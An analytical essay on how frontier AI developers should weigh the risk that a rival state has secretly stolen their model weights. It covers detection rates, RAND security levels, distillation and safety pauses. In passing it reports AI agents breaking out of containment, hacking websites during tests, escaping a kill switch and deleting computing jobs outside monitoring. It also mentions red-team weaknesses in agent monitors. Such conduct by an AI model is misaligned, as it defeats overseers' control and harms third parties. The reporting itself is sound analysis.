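# Wrongly assuming AI model theft versus wrongly assuming secrecy: the costs of each mistake

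## Model weights, theft and the two possible mistakes

A developer of a leading AI model usually cannot tell whether a rival state has secretly copied the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer therefore has to decide how fast to move and how hard to guard its work without knowing whether a rival has a copy. It can make two opposite mistakes. It may assume the weights are secret after a rival has stolen them, and slow down in the false belief that it is still ahead. Or it may assume they have been stolen when they haven't, and then race unnecessarily or stop protecting weights that are still secret.

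### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers and a comparatively short program for combining them. In training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the numbers in small steps until the model performs well. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. Finding the right numbers is expensive. The Israeli news report *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026) puts the companies' spending on their models in the billions. Copying the numbers afterwards costs almost nothing.

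Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the model keeps working as before and customers notice nothing. Any traces are in access logs or in the volume of data leaving the network. The size of the files helps the defender a little, because a cap on outgoing bandwidth makes a very large file slow to smuggle out. Such a cap is one of ten security controls that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed in its August 2026 risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Another is a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

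Some of a model's safeguards are separate from its weights, so a thief who took the weights would not get them. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, but Fable 5 runs behind a broader set of classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. ynet describes the central worry as a hostile group running the model itself, without some of the developer's safety mechanisms and with nobody from the company watching.

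On the other hand, stolen weights are useful only to someone who can run them. Running a leading model takes specialised chips, and a state that wanted thousands of copies running at once for research or hacking would need a data centre. It would also need engineers who could make the model run well on whatever chips it had, probably without the original team's software or notes. Building the next model from the stolen one takes more chips and more engineers. A well-equipped state might get the stolen model running in weeks, while a poorly equipped one might never manage it.

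### The lead, and why anyone would spend it

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. The developer can use that time for safety work, testing or delay instead of faster progress. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos 5. Its tests before release showed a large jump in the model's ability to attack computer systems, and the company held the model back from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready.

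Theft changes the sum. Suppose the rival would need *L* months to catch up by its own efforts. Suppose also that it would need *s* months to put a stolen copy to work, and *g* months more to close any gap between the stolen checkpoint and the developer's best model. The effective lead, meaning the lead that remains once anything the rival has stolen is counted, is then

*E* = min(*L*, *s* + *g*).

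Take a developer with a lead of twelve months, and a rival that has just stolen its newest checkpoint and needs two months to get it running. Here *g* is zero, so the effective lead is two months. If the developer now stops for six months of testing, it expects to resume with six months still in hand. In fact the rival will have had the same capability for four months by then. (The figures are invented, and the formula is crude, since a rival could work on *s* and *g* at the same time. It is good enough to sort the cases below.)

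### The two mistakes

Two facts matter: whether someone has stolen the weights, and which way the developer acts.

| | Developer acts as if the weights are secret | Developer acts as if a rival has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **A rival has stolen the weights** | *False belief in secrecy.* The developer spends a lead that has shrunk or gone. | The developer plans around the lead it really has. |
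| **Nobody has stolen the weights** | The developer can spend its lead, and its protection still protects something. | *False presumption of theft.* The developer races without need, or gives up on protection that was working. |

A false belief in secrecy means acting as if the weights were secret when someone has stolen them. A false presumption of theft means acting as if someone had stolen the weights when nobody has. The second mistake takes two forms, which do different damage. One developer who believes the weights have been stolen speeds up, while another concludes that expensive security is pointless.

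The table sorts decisions, and one company can make several at once. Its research managers may be delaying a training run because they trust the company's lead, while its security staff assume an intruder is already inside the network. Assuming a breach in order to look for one, or to limit what an intruder could reach, is ordinary good practice even if the network turns out to be clean. It becomes a mistake in the sense used here when the developer gives something up because of that assumption, such as a safety test or a working defence.

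Neither definition depends on what the developer thinks the odds are, despite the word "belief" in the first one. A developer might put the probability of theft at 30 per cent, but it must still choose whether to spend the next six months running the safety tests or training the next model, because both need the same chips and people. If the estimate is sound, about thirty out of a hundred developers in this position have lost their weights. Even if none of them reasoned badly about the evidence, about thirty would make the first mistake if they all acted on secrecy, and about seventy would make the second if they all acted on theft.

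Even if the chance of theft is only 30 per cent, acting as if the weights are still secret may be the wrong choice. Thirty wrong assumptions of secrecy could easily do more harm than seventy wrong assumptions of theft if each of the thirty were bad enough. A developer can also hedge by choosing a policy that does tolerably well whether or not the theft happened, such as testing for three months while keeping all security measures in place. A hedge falls between the table's columns, but it is still a single course of action that the developer has to choose before knowing which row applies.

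### What does not count as weight theft

A rival can catch up with a developer in several ways without obtaining its model weights, and a developer that doesn't distinguish between them will misjudge its own position.

The practice closest to weight theft is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The distiller sends the target many requests and trains its own model to imitate the answers, gaining capabilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic's August report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of skills such as coding, hacking or biology. Distillation shortens *L* but does not move the developer into the table's top row. But Anthropic expects that as it closes the legitimate routes to its models' abilities, with stricter customer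 checks and defences against distillation, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison.

Research ideas can leak too. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for methods that make training cheaper or improve its results. An insight can be short enough to send in a message or remember. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies, says that in 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into the internal messaging system of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and stole private information about the company's technology. A rival that gets only the insights must still pay for a training run. Stealing the weights avoids that expense, but without the insights the rival may struggle to build the next model.

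A developer can also lose its lead without any theft, if a rival's researchers reach the same capability unaided. If the developer keeps relying on its old lead, it is making an error about *L* that better security would not have prevented. From outside, theft and independent discovery can look alike. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that recent undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies threaten current encryption. As Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, an adversary could obtain the same discoveries through theft or through its own research. If encrypted traffic began to leak, the developer could not tell from the leak alone which had happened.

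Using a model without permission is different from stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, and had used it to run models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic shut the access down within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took any weights. Anthropic could cut the contractors off because the model ran on its own computers, but it could not do this to a thief who had the weights.

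### Three awkward cases

Suppose a rival stole a checkpoint a year ago and has had no access since. The developer's newest weights are secret but some older ones are not, so the definitions have to apply to each checkpoint separately. How much the old theft matters depends on *g*. If the rival needs two months to run the old model and nine more to bring it up to date, and would have needed twelve months on its own, the theft has shortened the developer's lead by one month. A developer that ignores the theft is wrong about the old checkpoint but hardly worse off. Age by itself is a poor guide to how much a theft matters, because an old checkpoint may still be close to the best model if progress has been slow, while a three-month-old copy may be far behind if progress has been fast.

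In the second case, a rival steals a copy but doesn't run it, perhaps because it lacks the chips or fears that using the model would reveal the theft. The weights have still been stolen, so a developer that acts as if they were secret is wrongly assuming secrecy. This mistake does no harm at first, but the developer's lead now depends on the rival's choices. If the rival acquires a data centre or stops worrying about detection, the effective lead drops to *s* + *g* from that day, and the developer gets no warning.

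The third case is theft by criminals. A gang that wants to run scams or extort the developer doesn't compete in AI research, so its theft doesn't in itself change the lead over any rival state. The table should still count the weights as stolen, because the gang can sell them and a state is an obvious buyer. It should record the harm separately. At first the danger is misuse by people running the model without safeguards. The lead shrinks only when a copy reaches someone with the computing power and staff to compete.

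### How well the leading developers can resist theft

In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, RAND set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It defined each level by the strongest kind of attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop, and it roughly estimated the size of each kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker the defences can probably stop | Approximate effort behind the attack |
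|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

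The step from SL3 to SL4 is the one that matters for a rival state. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the ratings came from security reviews and reached the newspaper through two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3, and that this was far short of what it takes to keep out a state as capable as China. Rosen said better security would require measures such as cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can see. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such measures could slow model development.

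Anthropic disputed the ratings, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise score, since an outsider may miss both undisclosed defences and weaknesses. It is a much weaker rebuttal of the main point, which Anthropic had itself conceded in August. Its risk report described the company's current protections as built to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The report put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope". It added that no leading developer, including Anthropic, meets the higher standard of stopping these attackers.

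Those protections are called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. ASL-3 is a tier in Anthropic's own safety policy and is separate from RAND's SL3, although both are meant to stop broadly similar attackers. According to the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic widened the standard's exclusions on 14 May 2025 to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Before then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy still covered state hacking programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, and described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers.

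The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner, consisting of the newspaper's two unnamed sources and Rosen. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar estimate, roughly SL3, for the leading AI companies in general. A determined state could probably have taken either company's weights. A security level doesn't indicate whether any state has tried.

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment that independent experts write for a group of governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have come to light in the year since. Faisal, Mehta and ynet, in their accounts of the Financial Times story, all describe companies that a state could steal from, but none mentions a completed theft. The contractors' access in April 2026 ended without any loss of weights. But a theft is publicly confirmed only if the victim or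 an intelligence agency notices it and decides to announce it, and either might prefer to keep quiet to avoid showing the thief how much it knows.

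## What a developer can conclude when it has detected no theft

An unverifiable compromise is a theft that the victim can neither confirm nor rule out with the evidence it can get. To the developer, it looks the same as no theft, because in both cases the model works and no alarm has gone off. When a developer has looked for a theft and found none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely it was to find a theft if one had happened.

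Investigators could prove a theft by finding the developer's weights on a rival's computers and matching them to the original, but nothing they could find would prove that no theft had occurred. A year of clean access logs rules out only thefts that would have left a trace in those logs. Traffic records come closest to proof. If the machines holding a checkpoint have sent out less data in total than the checkpoint contains, nobody has copied all of it over that connection. But a copy could have left by another route, and the records could be wrong.

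### Updating on silence

Let *p* be the probability of theft before the developer takes its own failure to detect one into account. Let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that the developer would have noticed a theft by now if one had happened. Silence can come about in two ways. Either someone stole the weights and the developer missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or nobody stole them, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability of theft after silence is the missed thefts' share of that total:

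P(theft | silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

Suppose 30 of 100 developers have had their weights stolen. If the detection rate is 20 per cent, six of the 30 detect the theft and 24 don't. In total, 94 developers have detected nothing, so each of them should put the probability that its weights were stolen at 24/94, or about 26 per cent. If the detection rate is 90 per cent, only three of the 73 developers that have detected nothing have had their weights stolen, and the probability falls to about 4 per cent.

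| Probability before silence | After silence, *d* = 20% | After silence, *d* = 50% | After silence, *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 13% |

The formula leaves out false alarms. Security teams investigate suspicious events all the time, and most turn out to be harmless, so "silence" has to mean that no alarm still pointed to theft after investigation.

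The same rule is simpler in odds, the probability of theft divided by the probability of no theft. Detecting no theft multiplies the odds by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the detection rate. A detection rate of 20 per cent therefore lowers the odds by a fifth, and a rate of zero leaves them unchanged.

A developer that doesn't know its detection rate can use the average of its guesses in the formula. If it thinks 20 per cent and 90 per cent are equally likely, the average is 55 per cent, and detecting no theft lowers a starting probability of theft of 30 per cent to about 16 per cent. That is slightly above the midpoint of 26 and 4 per cent, the results for the two rates separately, because detecting nothing is also weak evidence that the monitoring is poor.

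### How likely a developer is to notice

No developer can calculate *d* from its own records, because it can count the thefts it caught but not the ones it missed. The next best evidence is how quickly companies notice other problems on their systems. The record from 2026 isn't encouraging, although those incidents involved the companies' own AI models and contractors rather than spies.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At Anthropic, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The AI blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. In another case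 from the same August risk report, an AI agent working outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to ai.rud.is, staff discovered the agent because of the deletions and had no monitoring record to check what it had been trying to do.

For eleven months, a setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors' traffic also switched off the logging of whatever the filters would have caught. Anyone who checked that log would have found it clean, even though the detection rate was zero.

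Nobody in these cases was working hard to stay hidden, whereas a state's hackers would be. But a developer presumably watches its weights more closely than its test runs, and the weight files are large. Anthropic lists central monitoring for unusual activity among the controls on its weights, but it redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, as ai.rud.is notes, so an outsider can't use the list to estimate *d*. Anthropic can make a better estimate by having people attack its monitoring and counting how often they get past it. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Such exercises probably give an upper limit on *d*, because the testers may be less skilled than a state's best hackers.

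The detection rate also depends on how long ago the theft took place. If a developer has a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing a past theft, its detection rate is about 10 per cent after two months and 46 per cent after a year. The absence of a detected theft is therefore the weakest evidence of safety for the newest checkpoint, whose theft would usually shorten the developer's lead the most. If the thief used a gap that the monitoring never covers, the detection rate stays at zero however long the developer waits.

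### Where a starting probability could come from

The starting probability, *p*, is the chance that a capable state has made a serious attempt, multiplied by the chance that such an attempt succeeded. If both were known, *p* would be easy to calculate. For example, a 50 per cent chance of an attempt and a 60 per cent chance of success give 30 per cent. If the chance of an attempt were only 10 per cent, with the same chance of success, *p* would be 6 per cent.

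Security ratings help in estimating the chance that an attempted theft would succeed. Reviewers have put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, which is below the level needed to stop even a leading state's routine operations. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that "state-proof" security should mean that a Chinese operation among the state's top few hacking priorities would still fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time over two years. He equates this roughly with SL5, the top of the scale. Even a developer that met this standard would therefore face a 10 to 20 per cent chance of losing its weights to such an operation. The chance must be higher for a developer two levels lower, but nobody has measured by how much, and the 60 per cent above is a guess.

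The chance of an attempt is harder to estimate. Witnesses told a congressional committee in June 2026 that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, though others at the hearing warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, 2026). A month later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). This evidence makes attempts on AI companies likely, but it is weaker evidence that anyone has tried to steal the weights in particular, since these companies have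 other things worth stealing.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee gives reasons why a state might not bother. The weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. A state short of chips couldn't undercut the developer by selling access to the copy. And if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind the best ones, a stolen model adds little to what is already available. Banerjee sees more value in a model that the developer has not released, especially if the thief could use it to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic's August risk report describes a model, used only internally, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A developer should therefore set *p* separately for each checkpoint, and probably higher for those it has not released.

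The absence of any publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights is some evidence for a low *p*, but it is the same kind of evidence as the developer's own lack of detections. A developer that sets *p* low because no theft has been publicly confirmed, and then lowers it again because it has detected none itself, may be counting much of the same evidence twice.

### Why a state would hide its copy

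A state that has copied a model has good reasons to hide it. Banerjee mentions that it could damage the state's diplomatic relations if the world learned it had stolen a leading American model. The developer would also tighten its security if the theft became known, so the thief might get only "one chance". Banerjee doubts this last point, since security is hard and a capable attacker may get many chances. Even so, a thief that expects to want next year's model has a reason not to reveal this year's theft.

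A rival state also benefits from hiding a theft because a developer that doesn't know of it may keep pausing for tests while the thief catches up. Even if the developer investigates, it can miss the theft, just as German inquiries during the Second World War wrongly concluded that the Enigma cipher machine was secure.

A state that wants to hide a stolen copy of a model will avoid using it where the developer can see. It can run the model in its own research institutes or intelligence services without offering it to the public. This lowers the detection rate, and it means the state's public products may reveal very little about what it has.

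### What could count as a sign

A possible sign of theft multiplies the odds that a theft happened by the probability of seeing the sign if there was a theft, divided by the probability of seeing it if there wasn't. A sign that is just as likely without a theft is not evidence of one, however alarming it looks.

If a rival did offer a stolen model to the public, the developer could probably prove the theft. Banerjee describes one method, in which the developer trains its model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase and later types that phrase into the suspect model. An independently developed model would have almost no chance of reacting the same way. A model distilled from the original's ordinary answers would also be unlikely to, since those answers wouldn't contain the phrase. If the suspect model doesn't react that way, the developer learns much less, because the thief may have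 trained the reaction away or may be running the stolen copy somewhere the developer can't reach.

Finding one model's watermark in another model's outputs doesn't show that weights were stolen. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said officials were finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, Asia Times reports. He named no companies and offered no technical evidence, according to *Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms Could Face US Sanctions Over IP Theft*. Even if he is right, a watermark of this sort is a pattern in the text a model produces, and another model can pick it up by training on enough of that text. Bessent was talking about this kind of training, which is called distillation.

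Intelligence agencies may be able to observe the thief directly. A credible report that a particular institute was running a copy of the model would outweigh years of logs showing no theft, but people outside the agencies would find it hard to judge whether the report was credible. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote on 22 July 2026 that "we have information" that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* shows China's commerce ministry flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. The ministry would probably have denied the charge whether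 or not it was true, so the denial is little evidence either way.

A sudden jump in the performance of a rival's models is the sign of possible theft most likely to alarm a developer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, looked like such a jump. The Information reported that it topped a leading coding table, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Within hours, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early tests might overstate how well it did ordinary work.

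Much of the jump disappeared on a closer look. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put the model about six months behind the best American ones. Its preliminary score on an index that combines many tests was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. It was also the largest openly available model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and Moonshot had changed the architecture. thezvi thinks size alone explains many of the gains and distillation explains some of the rest.

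Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government evaluators found Kimi K3 significantly worse than other leading models at hacking. A direct copy of Fable 5's weights, which Mythos 5 shares, should have been good at hacking. A model trained on Fable 5's answers might well not be, because Fable 5's filters block dangerous requests. thezvi relays this explanation for Kimi K3's weakness and another, that openly available models are worse at complex reasoning.

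### The distillation advisory of September 2026

Two months after Kimi K3 appeared, three US agencies published an account of Chinese progress that doesn't require stolen weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had sent American models millions of requests and collected billions of tokens (word fragments). They called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' development work and thought the Chinese government probably knew of it. They also said Moonshot had drawn significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

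For a developer wondering about theft, the advisory matters because it makes a jump less surprising. Take the developer whose probability of theft stands at 26 per cent after silence. Suppose it first thinks that a rival's jump had a 30 per cent chance of happening if the rival had the weights and a 10 per cent chance if it was relying on its own research. The jump triples the odds, and the probability rises to 51 per cent. Then the developer learns that the rival has been distilling its models on a huge scale. It now thinks the jump had a 25 per cent chance of happening without theft. The jump multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the probability comes out at 29 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

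How much distillation explains Chinese progress is in dispute. Before the advisory, Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that it was not a crucial factor. He was responding to Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share was about 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert considered too few to matter much. Moonshot and MiniMax gathered perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens of text, which could improve a model meaningfully. But the best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and a developer can't get those attempts from another company's model.

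thezvi quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who also thought that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance. But Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds support for the agencies in Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, some of which discuss how to distil without detection. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Their finding is not fully independent, because they drew on the advisory.

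The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The error doesn't invalidate the general charge, which Anthropic and OpenAI had made independently, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

If Lambert and Ball are right, distillation accounts for less of the progress than the agencies think. A developer that treats the rest as evidence of theft overlooks the work Chinese companies do themselves. These companies have capable researchers, and Kimi K3's size and new architecture are public.

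Distillation could also conceal a theft. A rival that had stolen a model could run the copy privately and train its public model on the copy's answers. The public model would then resemble one distilled through ordinary accounts. The developer could check whether the requests in its logs add up to enough text to explain the resemblance, but it can't be sure it has counted them all. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that companies that distil models spread their requests over many providers and resellers to avoid detection. For Kimi K3, ordinary distillation is the simpler explanation, and the government says it has information to support it. But the agencies could investigate distillation because the requests had to pass through American companies' systems, whereas a stolen copy running in a Chinese government data centre would send no such requests.

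## The cost of slowing down on a lead that has been stolen

A developer with secret weights and a long lead can slow down to make its models safer without losing that lead, and many people who worry about advanced AI want it to do so. If a rival has secretly stolen the weights, slowing down gives the rival time to catch up or pull ahead.

### The argument for spending a lead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected American companies to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their research secret. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, but a lead of one or two months would leave none because both sides would race through the most dangerous period. He thought that period would begin when AI systems could do AI research themselves and progress sped up sharply.

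Aschenbrenner argued that a lead depends on security. He accepted that strict security slows research, but thought a country that kept its advances while working at 90 per cent of full speed would be far better off than one that worked at full speed and had them all stolen. He thought a rival would have gained little by stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but that the theft of a model that could automate AI research, just as that research was about to accelerate, could wipe out any lead the United States had.

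In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt compared several plans for reducing the risk of AI takeover, partly by how much lead time each plan leaves for safety work. A strong international agreement might leave about ten years. A leading company without much government help might have a few months, and it would have to be willing to use them for safety work.

Such a slowdown works as intended only if the safety work makes the developer's model less dangerous and the developer meanwhile stays ahead of less careful rivals. A hidden theft doesn't make the safety work less useful, but the developer may no longer be ahead when the work is done. Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt both know this, which is why they ask for security strong enough to stop a state. But a developer that knows of no theft still can't be sure that its security has worked.

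### Six months that are really two

Suppose a developer believes it is six months ahead of a rival state and stops improving its models for four months to test them. If its weights are secret, the developer is still two months ahead when the pause ends.

Now suppose the rival stole the newest checkpoint just before the pause and needs two months to get it running, so the developer's effective lead is two months. Halfway through the pause, the rival matches the developer's best model, and it spends the remaining two months improving the copy while the developer makes no progress. When the developer resumes work, it is two months behind but believes it is two months ahead.

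This result assumes that the rival has enough computing power both to run the copy and to do research with it, and that it improves the copy at the developer's usual pace. More generally, let *t* be the length of the pause, *E* the effective lead, and *r* the rival's pace as a fraction of the developer's usual one. If the pause lasts longer than the effective lead, the developer resumes

*r*(*t* − *E*)

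months behind, measured in months of its own normal progress. Changing the assumptions changes the outcome a good deal.

| What the rival has | Months until it matches the developer's present model | Where the developer stands after a four-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stolen | 6 | 2 months ahead |
| Newest checkpoint, improved at full pace | 2 | 2 months behind |
| Newest checkpoint, improved at half pace | 2 | 1 month behind |
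| Newest checkpoint, but no means of improving it | 2 | Level |
| An older checkpoint that needs more work | 5 | 1 month ahead |

In every row, the developer thinks it is two months ahead. It would also do better if it only slowed down. At half speed, it would make two months' progress in the four months and finish level with a thief working at full speed.

Some of this loss comes from the theft itself, which cut the lead from six months to two. The developer would have lost those four months even if it had found out the same day. The mistake adds only the effect of what the developer did differently because it didn't know. If it had known its lead was two months, it might have paused for one month and resumed a month ahead. Compared with that, the four-month pause leaves it three months worse off against the rival, in exchange for three extra months of safety work. If it would have paused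 for four months anyway, the mistake has not affected its position in the race.

The developer can also repeat the mistake. If it thinks it has a two-month lead, it may spend one of those months on another round of tests and end up three months behind. Normally a rival's new product would reveal the error, but a state that wants to hide its copy may not release a product.

### When the rival can't afford to use the copy

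The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a reason why stolen weights might be worth less than they seem. He considers a future in which developers stop enlarging their training runs and instead let finished models compute far more on each task, for example by reasoning for longer. If training stays at the level of GPT-4 while the computing per task grows a hundredfold, a thief saves only the cost of training a model of that level. That cost has been falling by a factor of about four each year as chips and methods improve. The thief must still pay to run the model, and running it as widely as customers use today's leading models would cost much more than the training it avoided.

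The developer needs just as much computing power to run the model, but it presumably has the data centres to supply it. A rival short of chips would have to run fewer copies, or run them more slowly, which lowers *r* in the six-month example. If the rival can improve the copy at only a quarter of the developer's usual pace, the developer resumes half a month behind instead of two months. If the rival also takes four months instead of two to find the chips, the developer resumes level with the rival.

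How much the extra computing reduces the value of stolen weights depends on where it is used. Ord also considers a future in which developers use it during training. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers directly, then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, by learning to predict the moves it would choose after a long search. The results of the expensive reasoning end up in the weights, so a thief gets them without paying for the reasoning. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which the best current models rely on, also uses computing to improve the weights. The reduction in value is therefore probably smaller for today's models than Ord's first scenario suggests.

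High running costs are even less of an obstacle for a state with a narrow purpose. As Ord points out, a user can apply a thousand times the normal amount of computing to one hard mathematical problem and the ordinary amount to everything else. A spy agency doesn't need to run millions of copies of a model to find a few valuable software flaws. High running costs may therefore preserve much of the developer's research lead but do little to stop the state from using the stolen model against particular targets.

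### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

Leading developers have recently delayed work for safety reasons, although for less than four months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework.

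OpenAI paused a second time after an incident on 20 September in a restricted training environment, described in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, a period covered in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Customers noticed nothing, because the pause applied only to internal research. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI had decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one with more safety measures. The delay to that model must therefore have been longer than eleven days. OpenAI also said that it might pause again as its models became more capable.

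During that pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic may lose sales by not releasing "Model 2", the internal model from its August risk report, but it doesn't give up a research lead. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic explains that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Its staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and the company wasn't slowing its development broadly. However, a rival that stole Model 2 would gain a research tool it couldn't get as a customer.

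OpenAI's stated reasons were about the behaviour and abilities of its own models. They don't show that OpenAI was relying on a lead or on its weights being secret. A company might well stop an unsafe training run even if it knew that a rival had a copy of its best model. But if a rival did have a copy, the delay would help that rival, whatever the reason.

The help would have been modest so far. The August pause lasted two weeks and covered only some reinforcement learning, and the September pause lasted eleven days. Even if all progress had stopped during both, OpenAI would have used less than a month of its lead, so with an effective lead of two months it would still have been more than a month ahead. The abandoned training run and the shelved model add to the delay, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much, since work on other models could continue.

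A theft would matter more if AI companies paused together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Such an agreement would remove each company's fear of losing ground to the others, but it would not restrain a state that had stolen a model from one of them. That state could keep advancing while all the companies paused, and it would need to have robbed only the company with the weakest security, provided that company's model was close to the best.

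### Defences planned around the wrong date

A developer can't warn its government about a theft it doesn't know about. Officials will keep planning as if the rival were months away from a capability it already has. They may also miss the chance to look for the stolen copy while few people in the rival state have access to it.

Defence against hacking shows how this could hurt people outside the AI industry. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which advances in AI could favour those who protect computer systems. OpenAI wants them to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. Suppose the developer in the example has a model that is good at finding software flaws, and gives hospitals and power companies early access and six months to make repairs. If a rival state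 gets a stolen copy running after two months, it will have the same tool while the repairs scheduled for the last four months are still unfinished.

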